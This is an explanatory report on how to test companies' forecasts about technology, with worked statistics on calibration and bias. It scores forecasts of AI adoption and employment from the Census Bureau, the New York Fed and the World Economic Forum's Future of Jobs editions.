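# Do companies' own forecasts and reports predict what their technologies do?

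## How a company's forecast can be tested

Companies regularly make public forecasts about their technologies, such as how many people will use a product, how many jobs it will change, or how often it will hurt someone. Investors, regulators and customers act on these forecasts, mostly before anyone can check them. The problem has become urgent with AI because the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also publish much of what outsiders know about those models' likely effects and dangers. Drug makers, car makers, telephone companies and aircraft builders made similar forecasts years or decades earlier, and many of those can now be compared with what happened.

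Checking a forecast against its result is difficult. In August 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region, and 13% of the service firms that used AI expected to lay off workers because of it within six months (Liberty Street Economics, *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?*, 2025). A year later, 4% reported such layoffs in the previous six months (Liberty Street Economics, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, 2026). The two figures don't test the forecast, because the second survey looked back only to about February 2026, when the forecast period had already ended. The share of service firms using AI also rose from 40% to 61% between the surveys, so the percentages describe different groups. The firms reported both figures themselves.

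### Four kinds of statement

Forecasts are hard to test partly because "forecast" covers several kinds of claim, which need different tests. All of them can be self-reports, meaning statements by a company, its managers or its staff about their own product, conduct or results.

A company's report about the present, such as "a fifth of our customers use it", makes no prediction. It can be tested against a count by a party that does not gain from the result, using the same definition. The definition can change the result substantially. The US Census Bureau asks hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they use AI, and by late 2025 about 10% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Most of that increase came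 from the change in the question.

When a firm forecasts its own conduct, such as how many people it will hire, it controls much of the outcome. The natural test is to compare each firm's plan with its later records. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, but on average the executives forecast that it would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected a rise of 0.5%. The forecasts run to roughly 2029, so nobody can yet say which group is closer.

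A company does not control what customers or society will do, so testing its forecasts about them requires outside figures and a record of what other forecasters expected at the time. A company has partial control over its sales, since it sets its prices and output but customers decide whether to buy. Firms forecast their sales fairly well. In *Surveying Business Uncertainty*, Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2019) followed about 1,750 American firms and found that their expected growth was highly predictive of their actual growth.

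Estimates of rare harms are the hardest to test because usually no harm occurs for a long time. Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100,000 uses. Going 1,000 uses without an accident is weak evidence for that estimate, because even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, at 1 in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. The test depends on exposure, the amount of use observed, measured in units such as miles, flights or patients. At 100,000 uses the two rates are easy to distinguish, with about one accident expected under the company's estimate and about a hundred under the higher rate.

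A harm estimate also needs a baseline rate to compare it with. If the older product has an accident once in 20,000 uses, the company is claiming a fivefold improvement. That comparison is valid only if people use both products in similar conditions.

### Bias, calibration and ranking ability

Suppose ten software firms each add a feature to their product. Each firm forecasts what share of its customers will use the feature a year later, giving a best guess and a range that it is 80% sure will contain the actual share.

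| Firm | Best guess (%) | 80% range | Outcome (%) | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5–15 | 3 | no |
| B | 14 | 9–19 | 10 | yes |
| C | 18 | 13–23 | 8 | no |
| D | 20 | 15–25 | 16 | yes |
| E | 24 | 19–29 | 12 | no |
| F | 28 | 23–33 | 15 | no |
| G | 30 | 25–35 | 19 | no |
| H | 36 | 31–41 | 20 | no |
| I | 40 | 35–45 | 33 | no |
| J | 50 | 45–55 | 24 | no |

Bias is an average error in one direction. The best guesses average 27% and the outcomes 16%, so these firms have a bias of 11 percentage points towards optimism.

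Forecasts are well calibrated when stated confidence matches how often they are right. Firms that are 80% sure should be right about eight times in ten, but these firms were right only twice. If the ten outcomes were independent, well-calibrated firms would get two or fewer right about once in 13,000 tries, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. They would get six or fewer right about one time in eight, so six hits would not be strong evidence of overconfidence. Ten forecasts can therefore reveal gross overconfidence but not mild overconfidence.

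Ranking ability means getting the order right, however large the errors. In 41 of the 45 possible pairs of firms in the table, the firm with the higher forecast also had the higher outcome. A customer could have used these forecasts with some success to predict which feature would catch on, even though nearly every number was badly wrong.

Forecasts can have some of these three properties and lack others. If every best guess is multiplied by 0.6 and the ranges stay as wide as before, eight of the ten outcomes fall inside them. A biased source can therefore be useful to anyone who knows its bias, though the 0.6 was calculated from these same outcomes and will help next year only if the firms err by the same proportion again. If all ten firms had instead given the same range, 5% to 25%, eight outcomes would also have fallen inside. Those forecasts would have almost no bias and be well calibrated,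 but they wouldn't help a reader predict which firms will do better than others.

Statisticians have a formula for this. When a forecast is a probability, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so that lower is better. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews how it splits:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

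Discrimination, which is closely related to ranking ability, measures how well the forecasts separate cases in which the event happens from cases in which it does not. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the event's overall frequency. For an event that happens 20% of the time, this score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the forecaster would have no miscalibration and no discrimination.

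Improving calibration alone can make forecasts worse. Resin examined a method for correcting the stated confidence of image-recognition programs. On one standard set of pictures, it cut the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.003, but the share of pictures the programs labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Conversely, Pohle (2020) points out in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that forecasts that always get the direction backwards are miscalibrated but still informative, since a reader who knows the pattern can reverse them.

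Executives tend to do much better on bias than on calibration. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, used surveys from 2001 to 2017 in which American finance chiefs forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%. But the executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time. Their ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, while ranges based on the market's history since 1950 would have been about 40 points wide.

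Experience helped only a little. After a miss, executives widened their next range by about 2 points, but by their ninth miss they no longer widened it at all. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found in *Managerial Miscalibration* that the executives who were too sure about the stock market were also too sure about their own firms' projects.

In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 finance chiefs in the same surveys gave a range that included the coming year's return, because the financial crisis surprised them all. This is closer to one miss than to 280, since forecasts that many companies make about the same event, or about the same technology in the same year, tend to be right or wrong for the same reasons.

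### Who gains from the error

Incentive bias is error in the direction that benefits the forecaster. A seller gains by promising wide use and little harm, while a company facing a new rule gains by predicting that compliance will be ruinously expensive. An article on regulatory budgets from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, describes how regulated firms have a reason to overstate costs and the agencies that write the rules have a reason to understate them. An executive at a firm that only buys a technology may have no stake in how the firm answers a survey, but may have one when talking to investors, who can interpret a forecast of job cuts as a forecast of savings.

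A forecast that errs in the company's favor does not establish a motive, however. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared advance estimates with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The advance estimates of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6, which is the pattern industry's interest would produce. But the paper traced many of the overestimates to mistakes about how much the rules would reduce emissions.

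A better test compares forecasters who stand to gain from a forecast with those who do not. The finance chiefs had nothing to gain from overestimating the stock market, and on average they did not. *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) likewise found that American managers did not on average overestimate their companies' sales growth, though they underestimated how much it would vary. Overly narrow ranges therefore seem to be common whether or not anyone profits from them. Forecasts that consistently err in one direction are better evidence that incentives are influencing the forecaster.

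### Who is left to count

The survivor effect is the distortion that comes from counting only the firms, products or studies that lasted. Say that twenty start-ups each promise to reach a million users within five years. Eleven close before then, and six of the remaining nine keep the promise. A journalist who interviews only those nine will find that two-thirds kept their promise, although only 30% of the original twenty did.

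Investment funds show the effect clearly. Over the 15 years to mid-2025, 52% of Australian funds closed or merged, according to a count by the index company S&P reported in *Over half of Australian funds have closed in 15 years* (Dew, 2025). The funds that disappear tend to have done worse. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* found that leaving out defunct American share funds overstated the typical fund's performance by roughly 50%, after adjustment for known drivers of returns. Dimensional is a fund manager with an interest in how investors judge its competitors, but the direction of the effect is hardly in dispute. Researchers can avoid the problem by listing the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then following every one. Surveys of firms have a milder form of the same weakness, because companies that go bankrupt drop out of later surveys.

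### Why a miss alone proves little

A company's forecast may miss and still be more accurate than an outsider's. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts of about 35,000 American manufacturing plants with later Census figures. The plants had forecast average sales growth of 2.8% for 2015 to 2017, and the actual figure was −0.17%. A neutral observer extending the recent trend would have made nearly the same mistake, because American manufacturing output had grown by 2.7% a year from 2010 to 2014 and then stalled. The miss is therefore not necessarily a sign of optimism. The plants' forecasts also accounted for almost twice as much of the variation in later growth as the plants' past records and other characteristics did, so their managers knew something that the historical data did not contain, even though their average forecast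 was wrong.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. A manufacturer that announces a dangerous fault and recalls the product will see fewer accidents than it forecast, but that shouldn't count against the forecast. The warning is a claim about what would happen if nobody acted, so testing it means finding places where nobody did, or estimating how much the action changed. But a company can cite its precautions to explain away a predicted harm that never came, so that explanation needs testing too.

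A forecast can be scored only if it gives a quantity, a date and an agreed way of counting. "Our product will transform the industry" has none of these. The survey of finance chiefs asked each of them for three numbers: a best guess of the market's return, a low return that the market had only a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high return that it had only a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. Managers can usually answer such questions. When Bloom and colleagues asked managers for five possible outcomes and the probability of each, 85% of the plants gave logically sensible answers. A company that publishes only a vague prediction could therefore probably have published a number.

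## Firms' forecasts of their own use of AI

A firm's forecast of whether it will use a technology should be relatively easy to get right. The firm makes the decision itself, the date is only months away, and it has little reason to exaggerate to a statistical agency that publishes only totals. American firms have been making such forecasts about AI since 2023, and the government has a fairly long record of whether they went on to use it.

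### How the Census Bureau asks

The data come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees. The Bureau splits the sample into six panels and surveys one every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes two questions about AI that the Bureau added in September 2023. One asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, and the other whether it would do so in the next six months. Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". About 16% of firms replied, and the Bureau weights the replies to represent all employers.

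Anyone can therefore compare the share of firms that expected in February to use AI with the share that reported using it in August. The two measures differ slightly. A firm that forecasts AI use, starts in the third month and stops in the fifth has forecast correctly, but it reports no use in the sixth. The forecast share should therefore be slightly higher than the reported share even if every firm forecasts its own use correctly.

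Undecided firms, by contrast, tend to make the published forecast too low, because it counts only firms that answer yes. In early 2024, 22.9% of firms did not know whether they would use AI within six months, while 6.6% expected to. If one in ten of the undecided firms had gone on to use AI, actual use would have exceeded the forecast by 2.3 percentage points, even if every firm that answered yes or no had predicted correctly.

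Some firms did predict a change in their use of AI, though. Bonney and colleagues found that 43% of the firms expecting to use AI were not yet using it, and that about one in seven users expected to stop.

### The change of question

In November 2025 the Bureau adopted a wider question, so that a shop that used AI only to write its advertisements could answer yes. Reported use jumped to 17.3% that month, according to Goldschlag, a researcher at the Economic Innovation Group. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), put the increase at 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so no single multiplier converts the old series into the new one.

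Because of the rewording, some forecasts can't be checked. Firms surveyed in the summer of 2025 predicted their use of AI in production, but six months later the Bureau no longer asked about that. The Bureau also collected no data during a federal shutdown that autumn. Comparing the summer forecasts with the new figures would make it look as though firms had badly underestimated their use of AI.

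Definitions matter even more when comparing surveys. In late 2025, the Census figure was 18% of firms. According to Allen, a survey of workers found that 41% used generative AI on the job, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The surveys count different things, and most American firms are tiny while most workers are at large ones. A forecast from one survey can therefore only be scored against later answers to the same survey.

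### Forecasts against later use

*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, July 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' forecasts in Census surveys from 2023 to 2026 with AI use six months later. At first firms took up AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. According to the bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average error was within 2 percentage points.

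A 2-point error matters more when fewer firms use AI. It would have been 40% of the total in early 2024, when 5% of firms used AI, but would be 10% of the total if 20% did.

In the most recent comparison in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, firms' forecasts were off by about 1 percentage point or less. According to TechInformed, a trade publication that covered the paper, over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The survey question's wording was the same both times. The paper itself gives a forecast of 22% for a slightly later period, November to January, so whether firms over- or underestimated their use depends on which weeks are counted.

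The firms' forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule would have been. Assuming no change from November's 17.3% would have given a figure almost 4 points too low. In the old series, use had grown by 3.9 points, or 68%, in a year. Extending that trend would have meant choosing between adding about 2 points, which gives 19%, and adding about 30%, which gives 22%. The firms' own answers were at least as close as either and did not require that choice.

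Firms' forecasts also rose before their use of AI sped up. Goldschlag noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, at the start of 2025. Extending the old trend would not have predicted that change.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts firms' forecasts of their AI use between 20% and 23% in every survey from December 2025 to May 2026. Actual use had reached 24.6% by late September, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

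| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months | Reported use about six months later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6.3% | 5.4% | Bonney and colleagues |
| February 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% | Bonney and colleagues; Allen |
| Early 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | Allen |
| Late 2025 (new question) | 20–22% | just over 21% | TechInformed; *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
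| Spring 2026 (new question) | 20–23% | 24.6% | U.S. Census Bureau; Kent Applied |

The 5.7% is calculated from Allen's growth figures. For the earliest forecast, TechInformed reports that firms expected use to grow by over a quarter and that it grew by 14%. The Census percentages imply much faster expected and actual growth, perhaps because the paper averages them differently, but in both versions use grew less than firms expected.

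Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve, in which firms got better at judging where AI would be useful to them, and say that a longer series is needed to confirm this. The evidence for learning is thin. The good recent match rests on a couple of quarters under a new question, and it may be easier to foresee that someone in the office will use a chatbot than that AI will become part of production. The spring 2026 forecasts were then at least a point and a half too low. The table does show that firms overestimated their use at first and underestimated it later, which we would not expect if they habitually exaggerated AI's prospects.

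Even if the share of firms that expect to use AI is close to the share that end up using it, many individual firms may have forecast wrongly. Suppose that 20 firms in 100 expect to use AI and 21 end up doing so. If 15 of the 20 followed through and six others changed their minds, the totals would differ by one, but 11 firms would have been wrong. The Bureau could check individual firms' forecasts, since it questions the same firms four or five times in a year, but Highfill and Samuels compared shares.

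Some industries' forecasts were much less accurate than the national average. In late 2025, firms in finance and in professional services underestimated how much their use of AI would grow by the second quarter of 2026. Part of that error may be noise, since Goldschlag puts the standard error of an industry's figure at 1 to 3 points. If the forecast and the outcome each have a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 5.5 points or more. That is larger than the rise of about 3 points that both industries had expected.

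The Census Bureau compiles these figures, but the firm that made a forecast also reports whether it came true. Allen suggests that companies may once have kept quiet about AI because of security worries, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it. A firm that exaggerates both its planned and its current use will look like an accurate forecaster.

### Did firms get what they wanted from AI?

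Highfill and Samuels also examined whether AI did what firms had adopted it to do. The Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey had asked firms that used AI in 2016 to 2018 why they did so. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of a process, to upgrade an outdated process, to automate tasks done by workers, and to expand the range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels compared how common each reason was in an industry with later changes in that industry's output, inputs and productivity.

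The clearest link was in industries where firms had adopted AI to widen their range, which later had relatively faster growth in labor productivity and in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined). The link was less clear where firms had wanted to automate tasks. Labor's contribution to output growth in those industries did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although they used more capital and bought fewer services from other firms. Where firms had wanted better processes, there were some changes, but Highfill and Samuels could not say how these related to the original aim. They also found that AI use was associated with heavier use of research and development, which may mean that firms are still preparing changes that do not yet show in the production figures.

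They call the link between motives and outcomes murky, and the data could hardly have shown a clearer one. Only 3.2% of firms used AI in 2016 to 2018, and they employed 12.6% of workers, according to earlier research that Bonney and colleagues cite. If every one of those firms had cut its labor needs by 10%, total labor use would have fallen by about 1.3%, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects an industry over several years. So the weak result doesn't show that the early adopters failed. A motive also doesn't specify an amount or a date, so even perfect data could show only whether things had moved in the intended direction.

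### The New York Fed's region

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region about AI every August, and they appear to have underestimated how much they would use it. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, reported that 40% of service firms were using AI in August 2025 and 44% expected to use it over the next six months. In August 2026, 61% said they had used it in the past six months.

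As with layoffs, the second survey looked back only to February 2026, when the forecast period ended. A rough correction is to assume that adoption rose steadily over the year. By February, about 50% of service firms would then have been using AI, compared with a forecast of 44%, and about 38% of manufacturers, compared with a forecast of roughly a third.

The previous year's forecasts were closer for service firms. In Liberty Street Economics' *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), 32% of them planned to use AI within six months. Their use rose from 25% to 40% over the following year, so if the rise was steady, about 32% were using AI after six months. Manufacturers planned no increase from 16%, but 26% were using AI a year later. The bank described its question more narrowly in 2024, as covering AI that helped to produce goods or services, so some of that growth may again be due to wording.

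Firms count as using AI in these surveys even if they use it very little, which makes their use easier to predict. In 2026, the typical service firm that had adopted AI reported that only 17% of its workers used it, and the typical manufacturer 7%, according to Liberty Street Economics. Three-quarters of service firms called their investment minimal to modest. A firm can correctly predict that it will buy a few subscriptions without knowing much about how they will affect its business.

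### Why firms know themselves better than the market

Firms' forecasts about other parts of their business have also matched results well on average. The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, asks finance chiefs each quarter about their companies' prospects. The internet appendix to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares year-ahead forecasts with actual growth in revenue, prices, wages and unit costs. It averages the answers for 14 sectors in each year from 2022 to 2025, giving 56 pairs of forecast and outcome for each measure. Forecasts and outcomes matched closely on all four measures.

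This evidence calls for caution because the companies reported their own results, and averaging by sector hides the mistakes of individual firms. Inflation also rose and fell for everyone in those years, so a finance chief who just read the news would have got part of the pattern in prices and wages right. Baslandze and colleagues also had a stake in the forecasts being accurate, because their main paper, on the productivity gains that finance chiefs attribute to AI, relies on them. But they also checked the revenue forecasts against an outside figure, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's measure of sales growth in the whole American economy. The match was reasonable from 2022 to 2025, but in 2021 the finance chiefs missed the strong recovery from the pandemic.

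Companies in the same survey made a bolder forecast about AI. About 59% said they had invested in it in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. The measures differ, since the 2025 figure comes from a yes-or-no question and the 2026 figure counts any firm that planned to spend anything.

Finance chiefs look much worse when they give ranges for the stock market. Ben-David and colleagues collected more than 13,300 of their forecasts over ten years, and ranges meant to contain the market's return 80% of the time did so 36% of the time. The executives lowered the bottom of the range when markets were uncertain, but not nearly enough, and they did worst in those periods.

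The findings differ partly because Baslandze and colleagues tested average forecasts, while Ben-David and colleagues tested forecast ranges. Finance chiefs' stock market forecasts were also close on average, but those who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms. The CFO Survey's accurate averages therefore don't show that its respondents know how wrong they might be.

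Still, there are good reasons to expect people to forecast their own firm better. Managers set their own prices and wages and decide which software to buy. Much of next year's business is already set out in contracts, order books and budgets that outsiders cannot see. Stock prices are harder to forecast because they already reflect what investors can foresee, and later changes come mostly from news.

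Firms also change slowly. In early 2024, 68% of firms using AI expected to continue and 80% of those not using it expected not to start, so a manager who forecast no change would usually have been right. Many errors cancel out when thousands of managers forecast for their own firms, but managers who all forecast the same stock index tend to make similar errors, as they did in 2008.

These advantages shrink when something outside the firm drives the result, as the recovery of 2021 did. They are also weaker at large companies, where the person filling in the form may not know what other departments are doing. In the Census Bureau's early data, firms that could not say whether they were using AI averaged 49 employees, compared with 19 for firms that said they were not.

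## Employers' forecasts of jobs gained and lost

Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. Predicting what a technology will do to their workforce is harder, because a manager who knows the firm will buy a chatbot subscription may not know whether it will then need fewer clerks. The longest series of workforce forecasts comes from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss non-profit that hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Since 2016 it has published five editions of its Future of Jobs report. For each, it asked executives at large companies, mostly heads of human resources, which jobs would grow and which would shrink over the next four or five years.

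According to the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), the first group of companies expected technology and other changes to destroy 7.1 million jobs in 15 economies by 2020 and to create 2.1 million. Later editions gave much larger numbers, and the forecast switched between a net loss and a net gain three times.

| Edition | Companies surveyed | Due | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net | Jobs covered |
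|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | over 350 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.1 million | −5 million | 15 economies |
| 2018 | 313 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million | large firms, excluding agriculture |
| 2020 | about 300 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million | 15 industries in 26 economies |
| 2023 | 803 | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million | 673 million jobs |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million | 1.18 billion jobs |

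Forecast losses rose more than tenfold between the first two editions of the World Economic Forum's jobs report. The Forum attributed the better net outlook in 2018 to businesses' improved understanding of what technology offered, but that can't explain why forecast losses also grew. The editions also cover different kinds of work. The 2018 edition left out agriculture, while in *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) farmworkers top the list of growing occupations, with 35 million more jobs by 2030. That increase is equal to nearly half the net gain of 78 million across all occupations, yet probably few of the world's 200 million farmworkers work for the kind of company that answers the survey. In the 2025 report, employers expected AI and information processing to create only 11 million of the 170 million new jobs and displace only 9 million of the 92 million lost.

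### How a few hundred companies become a worldwide number

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* explains the calculation in a footnote. The companies estimated what share of their staff worked in emerging, stable and declining roles in 2018 and what share would in 2022. On average, they expected emerging roles to rise from 16% to 27% of staff and declining roles to fall from 31% to 21%. The Forum then applied these shares to employment figures from the UN's International Labour Organization, an estimate for 2018 and a projection for 2022. Because only large companies had answered, it counted only the share of workers employed by large businesses, which it assumed would stay the same.

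The 313 companies surveyed, which employed over 15 million people, forecast that they would lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The published figures were 75 million and 133 million, so each job in the survey counted as about 76. If one company had forecast another 1,000 job losses, the published loss would have risen by roughly 76,000.

The World Economic Forum extended the figures to large firms worldwide in its full report, but to large firms in 20 economies in its press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018). The full report also presents the two numbers as one result from a range of estimates, and the Forum advised readers to treat them with caution. The press release gave only that pair of numbers and put the net gain of 58 million in its headline.

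Whether a forecast shows a net gain or loss of jobs can depend on the projected size of the workforce. In 2020 employers expected redundant roles to shrink from 15.4% to 9% of their staff by 2025 and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%. Those answers imply more jobs lost than gained, yet the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) forecast 85 million lost and 97 million gained. If the Forum used the same method as in 2018, a workforce growing from about 1.47 billion to 1.57 billion would produce both numbers. With no growth, the same answers would have produced about 94 million jobs lost and 84 million gained. The net gain therefore probably came from the projected growth of the workforce, not from what employers said about their own companies.

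The companies were not a random sample either. In 2016 the Forum approached the 100 largest employers in each industry, and in 2018 it recruited through its own members and partner associations. Companies with ambitious automation plans may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about the future of work, and a larger sample would not remove any such bias.

Some of the people involved stood to gain from forecasts of upheaval. Heads of human resources become more important if a company must retrain half its staff. The World Economic Forum's partners on the 2016 project included Microsoft and the staffing companies Adecco and ManpowerGroup. The press release for the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* quoted the chief executives of Coursera, which sells online courses, and Randstad, which places workers with employers. These interests are a reason to check whether the forecasts tend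 to overstate change, but they do not show that anyone skewed their answers.

### The forecast that the Forum scored

Besides counting jobs, the Forum asks executives what share of work tasks machines do, so readers can compare the answers in one edition with the forecasts in an earlier one.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, more than half by 2025 |
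| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly technology, 30% people and technology together | roughly a third each by 2030 |

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) reported that companies had automated more slowly than they had expected. In October 2020, companies estimated that machines did 33% of tasks and forecast 47% by 2025. A steady rise would have reached about 40% by the spring of 2023, but companies reported 34%, an increase of one point instead of seven. They lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027.

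The 2018 forecast missed by more. Companies had expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 points by 2022, but it rose by about 5. In 2020 the share was 33%, already behind the pace needed to meet that forecast. Even so, the Forum wrote in *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025*, a chapter of its 2020 report, that its 2018 finding still held and that people and machines would do equal shares of the work by 2025.

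In 2023 companies lowered their forecast, postponing to 2027 the level they had once expected in 2022. Even so, the new forecast required machines' share to grow by 2 points a year, about five times the pace of the previous two and a half years. Anyone who had assumed in 2020 that the share would not change would have been off by one point in 2023.

The exact size of the miss is uncertain for three reasons. Nobody measures the hours of work that machines do, so executives supplied both the forecast and the outcome. The 2018 survey covered 12 industries in 20 economies and the 2023 survey covered 27 industry groups in 45 economies, a change that could by itself move the average by a few points. Executives may also stop counting automation once they are used to it. For example, an accountant whose software has matched invoices for ten years may describe the job as human work. None of these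 problems is obviously large enough to hide most of an expected rise of 13 points.

### Why 2025 produced no final score

The 47% forecast was for 2025, but by then the Forum had changed the question. It had asked employers to divide all tasks between people and machines, and it now added a third group for tasks that the two do together. Employers estimated that 47% of tasks were done mainly by people alone, 22% mainly by technology and 30% by both together.

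Comparing these answers with the old forecast depends on how much of the shared work is credited to machines. Their total is 22% if they are credited with none of it and 52% if they are credited with all of it, and the forecast lies within that range. If machines do half of the shared work, their total is 37%, which is 10 points below the forecast. They would have to do more than 80% of the shared work for the forecast to be right. The forecast was probably too high, but the published figures can't prove it.

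The new categories describe work with a chatbot better than the old ones did, because a person who edits a machine's draft is doing part of the task. But the Forum could have asked some companies both the old and new questions, as a statistical agency might when it changes a series. That would have allowed a proper test of the 2020 forecast.

### Checking the job counts

Three of the five job forecasts have passed their target dates, but labor statistics can test only parts of them. Statistical agencies count how many people work in each occupation and industry. Their figures can show that there are fewer bank tellers, but not how many of those jobs were lost to technology, to a recession or to customers moving away. The official figures therefore include no count to compare with the forecasts of jobs "displaced" and "created" by a change in the division of labor.

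Even the net loss forecast in 2016 would be hard to detect. The 15 economies had about 65% of the world's workers, or roughly 2 billion people, so a net loss of 5 million over five years would be 0.25% of them. Ordinary growth in the working population would hide it. The forecast was also unclear about whether employment would be 5 million lower than in 2015 or 5 million lower than it would otherwise have been. In the second case, the forecast could be right even if total employment rose by 100 million.

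Some forecasts of direction are easier to test. In 2016 the companies expected job gains to exceed losses in only five of the 15 economies: the United States, Britain, Mexico, Turkey and the group of Southeast Asian countries. They expected office and administrative jobs to fall most, and healthcare to have the worst outlook of any industry. Labor statistics could show whether these forecasts were right, even if the totals were wrong.

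The pandemic also spoils much of that test. The first forecast fell due in 2020, when governments closed shops, hotels and offices for reasons that no human resources chief had considered in 2015. Scoring it at the end of 2019 would avoid this problem but cut a year from a five-year forecast. The 2018 edition's forecast fell due after employment had collapsed and recovered, which moved workers between industries. The Forum published the 2020 edition when employment was unusually low, so any forecast of growth was likely to look good by 2025.

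The pandemic also affected the forecasts. When the World Economic Forum first asked employers in 2016, they expected 35% of workers' skills to be disrupted over the following years. The figure rose to 42% in 2018 and 57% in 2020, then fell to 44% in 2023 and 39% in 2025. The Forum attributes the high forecasts after 2016 to the pandemic and to rapid advances in technology. Employers who had just rearranged their whole workplace in a few weeks expected the disruption to continue, but much of it did not.

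### Layoffs and hiring over the next six months

Even when forecasting only six months ahead, service firms that used AI expected many more layoffs than they later reported. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's August surveys ask firms about AI and their workforce over the past six months and, in at least the first two years, also asked about the next six. In August 2024, 10% of service firms using AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, and about 13% expected to do so in the next six. A year later, 1% reported layoffs, and 13% again expected them.

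| Service firms that used AI | Reported, August 2025 | Expected for the next six months | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers because of AI | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI | 12% | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers because of AI | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | just over a third | nearly half | just over a third |

When the economists who run the surveys reported the second forecast of 13% on Liberty Street Economics in 2025, they warned that about the same share had expected layoffs a year earlier and that very few had made them.

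Each survey covers only the months since February, when the previous August's forecast ends, so the surveys collected no reports of layoffs during the autumns and winters between August 2024 and August 2026. If firms tend to cut staff around the turn of the year, the surveys would miss those cuts every time. But the forecasts could have been right only if layoffs jumped each autumn and fell back by spring, and nothing in the answers suggests that pattern.

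Another weakness is that the samples are small, because the percentages count only firms that use AI. If 200 service firms answered each August, the surveys would include 50 AI users in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 122 in 2026, of which five, one and five would have reported layoffs. Changes from one year to the next may therefore reflect decisions at a handful of firms. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between the forecast and the later report. If 13% of service firms using AI were really laying people off, a sample of 122 would include five or fewer firms with layoffs less than one time in a thousand.

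Firms' forecasts of hiring cuts were proportionally closer than their forecasts of layoffs. Nearly a quarter of the firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people because of it, and 15% of users later said they had. Both forecasts were too high by about nine percentage points, but the share of firms reporting hiring cuts was roughly three-fifths of the share that had expected them, compared with less than a third for layoffs. That makes sense, since a manager can leave a post empty without paying severance or telling anyone. It is also easier for a firm to believe that it has cut hiring because of AI, since this depends on the respondent's opinion of how many people the firm would otherwise have hired, whereas a layoff is an event.

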